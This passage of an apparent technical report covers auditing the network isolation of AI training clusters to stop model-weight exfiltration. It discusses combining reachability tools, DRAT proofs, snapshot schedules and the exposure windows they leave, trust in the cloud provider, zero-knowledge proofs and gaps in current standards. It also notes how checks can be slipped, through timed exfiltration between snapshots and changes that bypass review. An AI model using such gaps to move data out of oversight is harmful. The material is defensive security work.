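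An auditor should combine two tools' results by taking every path that either of them reports. The network passes only if M₁ ∪ M₂ is empty, where M₁ and M₂ are the sets of packets that the two tools report as able to get out. The combined result is sound for isolation if at least one of the tools is.

Two tools are less independent than they look. Suppose each misses a real path in 1% of cases. If their errors were unrelated, both would miss it in 1 of 10,000 cases. If half of each tool's errors come from a shared cause, such as an ambiguous line in the provider's documentation, both will miss it in at least 1 of 200 cases. If both read the same incomplete snapshot, both will miss any path that depends on the missing data.

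The invariant also needs an independent check, since Anthropic and its testing partner differed in 2026 over whether a test should have internet access. The auditor could use the stated policy to write a list of exceptions before seeing the laboratory's own list A, and then compare the two. Each difference is either a mistake or an undocumented decision, and the laboratory should have to explain which.

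### A "no path" result that a small program can check

An engineer can check a path reported by a solver by following it hop by hop, but has nothing to follow when the solver reports no path. A bug that made the solver give up early would produce the same answer as an isolated network. Karthikeyan, Kharitonov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* that leading SAT solvers run to hundreds of thousands of lines of code and can contain subtle bugs.

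Solver developers deal with this by having the solver write a log of its reasoning that a much simpler program can check. The usual format is DRAT. The log is a list of statements, each of which should follow from the original formula and the statements before it, and the last is a contradiction. To check a statement, the checker assumes it is false and works out the immediate consequences. If these conflict, the statement holds. Researchers have also proved some checkers correct by machine.

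DRAT handles only variables that are true or false, whereas MonoSAT, the solver Tiros uses, also reasons about graphs. *DRAT Proofs of Unsatisfiability for SAT Modulo Monotonic Theories* (2024), by Feng, Hu and colleagues, most of them at AWS, presents an efficient way to express the graph reasoning in DRAT.

The training subnet with a default route and a narrow filter makes a small example. A packet needs two links to get out. Link a, the default route, is open only if the destination is outside 10.20.0.0/16. Link b, the filter, is open only if the destination is inside it. The proof goes:

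1. Suppose the exit is reachable.
2. If a is closed, the exit is unreachable. So a is open.
3. Since a is open, the destination is outside 10.20.0.0/16.
4. So b is closed.
5. If b is closed, the exit is unreachable, which contradicts step 1.

An ordinary checker can confirm steps 3 and 4, but steps 2 and 5 depend on the shape of the graph. Feng and colleagues define reachability with two rules:

reach(source)

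if reach(i) and edge(i, j) is open, then reach(j)

For each claim that the exit is unreachable, the solver also supplies a witness, which divides the nodes into those a packet can still reach and those it cannot. In step 5, the server and the edge of its subnet are on the reachable side, and the NAT gateway and the exit are on the other. The checker confirms that every link from the reachable side to the other is closed. Here b is the only such link. These links are called a cut, and checking them takes a single pass through the graph, however long the solver took to find them. An error in the witness can lead the checker to reject a true claim but not to accept a false one.

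Feng and colleagues tested the method on 24 artificial networks that resemble Tiros queries, with 1,513 to 15,524 links each, and on 24 circuit-board problems. Recording the log slowed the solver by an average of 14.1% on the networks and 7.41% overall, and by 28.8% in the worst case. With a 14.1% slowdown, the median MonoSAT run in Amazon Inspector would take about 1.6 seconds instead of 1.4.

The checker confirmed all 48 proofs. The usual alternative, which turns the whole graph into true-or-false variables before solving, also solved the 24 networks, but the checker could confirm only 11 of those proofs within an hour. Feng and colleagues also produced and checked proofs for hard queries that AWS had collected from production over several weeks, but outsiders can't repeat that test because the queries are proprietary.

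With such a proof, an auditor no longer has to trust the solver, but still has to trust the checker, the two reachability rules and similar rules for comparing addresses. The proof covers only the formula, so the auditor must also confirm that the formula describes the signed snapshot by repeating the translation from snapshot to formula. A laboratory would have to ask AWS for the means to do that.

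### Checks on a schedule and checks before a change

Suppose an operator takes a snapshot every I minutes, the analysis takes d minutes, and closing a bad path takes another r minutes. A path that opens just after one snapshot and stays open lasts for

I + d + r

minutes, and one that opens at a random time lasts I/2 + d + r on average. With five minutes for the analysis and ten for the repair, the exposure window is:

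| Time between checks | Longest exposure | Average exposure | Data out in the longest window, at 10 megabits a second | At 100 gigabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 182 days | 91 days | 20 TB | 197,000 TB |
| 1 day | 24 h 15 min | 12 h 15 min | 109 GB | 1,091 TB |
| 1 hour | 75 min | 45 min | 5.6 GB | 56 TB |
| 5 minutes | 20 min | 17.5 min | 1.5 GB | 15 TB |

Both versions of the payment-card standard require rule reviews at least every six months. Even with a check every five minutes, someone could copy a terabyte of weights fifteen times between checks if the link is uncapped.

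If a path is open for only ten minutes at a random time, an hourly snapshot has a one-in-six chance of catching it. An attacker who knows the schedule can reduce that chance to zero, so the operator should vary the snapshot times.

Checking each change before deployment, as Bridgewater did, removes the window for any change that is checked. But if two engineers separately test the default route and the wider filter from the running example against the same snapshot, both changes pass, and together they open the path. The system should therefore test changes one at a time, each against a snapshot that includes all earlier changes, and engineers have to deploy them in the same order.

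The same two settings can also expose the subnet partway through a single change. Suppose an engineer wants to replace a default route and a narrow filter with no default route and a wide filter. Both configurations are safe, but if the filter changes first, the subnet has an open path until the route is removed. Either the check has to cover every intermediate state, or the engineer has to remove the route first.

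Anyone with administrator rights can still change a setting directly, and routers can learn new routes automatically, so an operator needs both kinds of check. The auditor can connect them by applying every logged change to the snapshot from the start of the week and comparing the result with the snapshot from the end. A difference means that somebody bypassed the check or that the log is incomplete. Payment-card assessors do a small version of this when they compare a sample of firewall changes with the change records.

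An auditor can check these results only if the laboratory keeps them. According to AWS's *How Reachability Analyzer works*, the tool deletes each analysis 120 days after its creation, so an auditor who visits once a year would find results for only the last third of the year. The laboratory should save each result elsewhere, with the snapshot, its signature, the query and the tool's version, so that the auditor can rerun any analysis.

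### When the cloud provider supplies the verdict

If a laboratory relies on Reachability Analyzer, AWS supplies the network, its description, the model, the solver and the verdict. AWS knows its software best, but if an AWS interface that describes the network omits a connection, the tool will miss it too, and the auditor has no independent source to check the answer against. AWS also has a commercial interest in customers believing that its networks are secure.

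AWS addresses such concerns with outside audits. AWS's *Compliance validation* explains that third-party auditors assess its services under several programmes and that customers can download the reports. AWS's *Create your reports for compliance (such as PCI-DSS)* suggests that a customer can then show its own auditor AWS's payment-card report as evidence for AWS's share of the work. Coalfire's *Compliance and security on AWS* confirms that Coalfire audited various AWS services against the payment-card standard.

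These reports are useful evidence that AWS runs its network carefully, but they are about protecting card data. A laboratory's auditor should find out which services each report covers and whether the assessor tested security group enforcement or only read about it.

The auditor can depend less on AWS by reading the settings directly and running Batfish on a separate computer. AWS then supplies only the network and its description, and the auditor can compare the two by sending test packets that the settings should block. A laboratory that owns its cluster supplies both itself, so its auditor has to rely on signed switch tables, physical inspection and a tool that the laboratory does not control.

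### Showing the result without the map

Attackers could also use a snapshot to learn the network's layout, so a laboratory has good reason not to publish it. The 2024 payment-card standard allows organizations to disclose internal addresses and routes only to authorized parties. The simplest solution is to authorize the auditor to examine the snapshot on a computer that never leaves the site, and to take away only the verdict.

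The laboratory can then publish the claim, the auditor's signature and a hash of the snapshot. In a dispute, it can show the snapshot to a second auditor, who checks that the hash matches. The laboratory should add a secret random number to the snapshot before hashing it, so that an outsider cannot identify the configuration by hashing guesses.

Some laboratories may not want any outsider to see the network. A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and cryptographers have built such proofs for the statement "this formula has no solution". The verifier sees the formula but learns little else beyond the length of the proof. The method needs a lot of memory. In tests by Karthikeyan and colleagues, the earlier protocol handled 220 of 510 proofs from a 2002 solver competition with 32 GB of memory, and their improved version handled about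 62% more.

These protocols are designed for a formula that everyone can see, and here the formula describes the network. Hiding it without further checks would let a dishonest laboratory prove that an invented network has no exits. In *Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge*, Shen, Huang and Jin (2026) solve a similar problem for chip designs. They split the formula into a secret part and a public part, then check that the two fit together. For a cluster, the secret part would hold the subnets, routes and filters, and the public part would hold the invariant and the rules for how each component behaves. Shen and colleagues expect their approach to work for other kinds of system but have built it only for circuits, such as one component of a common encryption method.

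Even then, someone trustworthy has to confirm that the secret part describes the real cluster. The provider could do this by signing a hash of each snapshot, so no outside auditor would have to see the settings.

Several organizations could also run the analysis jointly on encrypted data, so that none sees the others' part of the network. *Seagull* (2024) describes attempts to run graph searches this way, which is difficult because a graph search normally needs complete information about every link and policy. For now, an auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement is by far the most practical choice.

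### What current standards require of AI clusters

No widely used standard yet describes an audit like this for an AI cluster. In February 2026, FAI published a gap analysis of the main candidates, including three sets of security guidelines and an AI risk framework from the US standards agency NIST, the international standard ISO/IEC 27001, the SOC 2 audit scheme and the Cloud Security Alliance's lists of controls. FAI concluded that they work well in ordinary data centres but were not designed for AI training.

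Some gaps in the standards affect isolation directly. The standards do not define model weights and checkpoints as critical data, so an assessor may not ask where they can be sent. The standards also rely on firewall inspection, which GPU fabrics do not allow, and lack agreed terms for events such as the theft of weights. An operator therefore has to treat its cluster as an ordinary data centre or invent its own controls. An auditor cannot easily compare such controls between laboratories.

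FAI recommends adapting an existing standard. An operator would start from NIST's controls for high-impact systems and document where GPU fabrics and management networks need something different. The payment-card standard's objective for outbound traffic would be a good model for one addition, with "training environment" replacing "cardholder data environment". The test procedure would have to be stricter. It would need to include relays and management controllers among the sources it tests, and to run before every change.

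*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft that NIST opened for comment in July, is meant as groundwork for later guidelines. It divides an AI data centre into zones for computing, storage, outside access and management. Guo and Tomlinson observe that traditional audits rely on snapshots, and argue that AI data centres need automatic, real-time logs wherever data moves. They also suggest rate limits on the gateways of some high-security sites. The draft leaves buildings, power and cooling, supply chains and staff to a separate project.

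### A sample claim

Until a standard exists, a laboratory has to state for itself what it has shown. For a version of the running example in which file servers inside the VPC store the checkpoints, the claim might read:

> From 09:00 UTC on 1 December to 09:00 UTC on 8 December 2026, the settings of VPC 10.20.0.0/16 let no IPv4 packet leave the VPC from a training server, or from any machine that could hold a training server's data, except TCP packets from the proxy at 10.20.32.10 to port 443 at 198.51.100.0/28.

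The scope would follow:

| Part of the claim | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Sources (S) | All 4,096 addresses in 10.20.0.0/20, the file servers, the proxy and every other machine in the closure C |
| Destinations (D) | Everything outside the VPC, including the office network, other VPCs and AWS's own services |
| Packets (P) | Every IPv4 header, whatever the protocol, including forged source addresses |
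| Times (T) | The whole week, with a check before every change and a signed snapshot at varying times, about once an hour |
| Layer (L) | Configuration |
| Exceptions (A) | The proxy's connections to sixteen package-server addresses |
| Tools | Batfish for all packets; Reachability Analyzer for TCP and UDP between selected pairs |

The claim also needs a list of assumptions, with the evidence for each:

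1. The snapshots include every account and connection. The auditor read the settings directly from AWS and compared them with the bills.
2. Batfish models the AWS features in use correctly. The second tool agreed on the selected pairs, and both tools found a path that the auditor had deliberately added to a copy.
3. The VPC has no IPv6 addresses, traffic mirrors or storage endpoints, and Amazon's DNS server is switched off there. The auditor checked this in every snapshot.
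4. No change bypassed the check. The auditor applied the week's change log to the first snapshot and obtained the last.
5. AWS's equipment applies the settings as written. The evidence is AWS's audit reports and the laboratory's own test packets.
6. The package server does not pass data to outsiders. The laboratory's security team judged this and recorded its reasons.
7. Nobody took data out through a serial console, on a drive, or by radio, sound or timing. The claim relies on separate controls for these.

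A reader can challenge each assumption separately. If somebody later finds a storage endpoint in the snapshot from 4 December, the third assumption fails, and the laboratory has to withdraw its claim for the period starting at the last snapshot without one.
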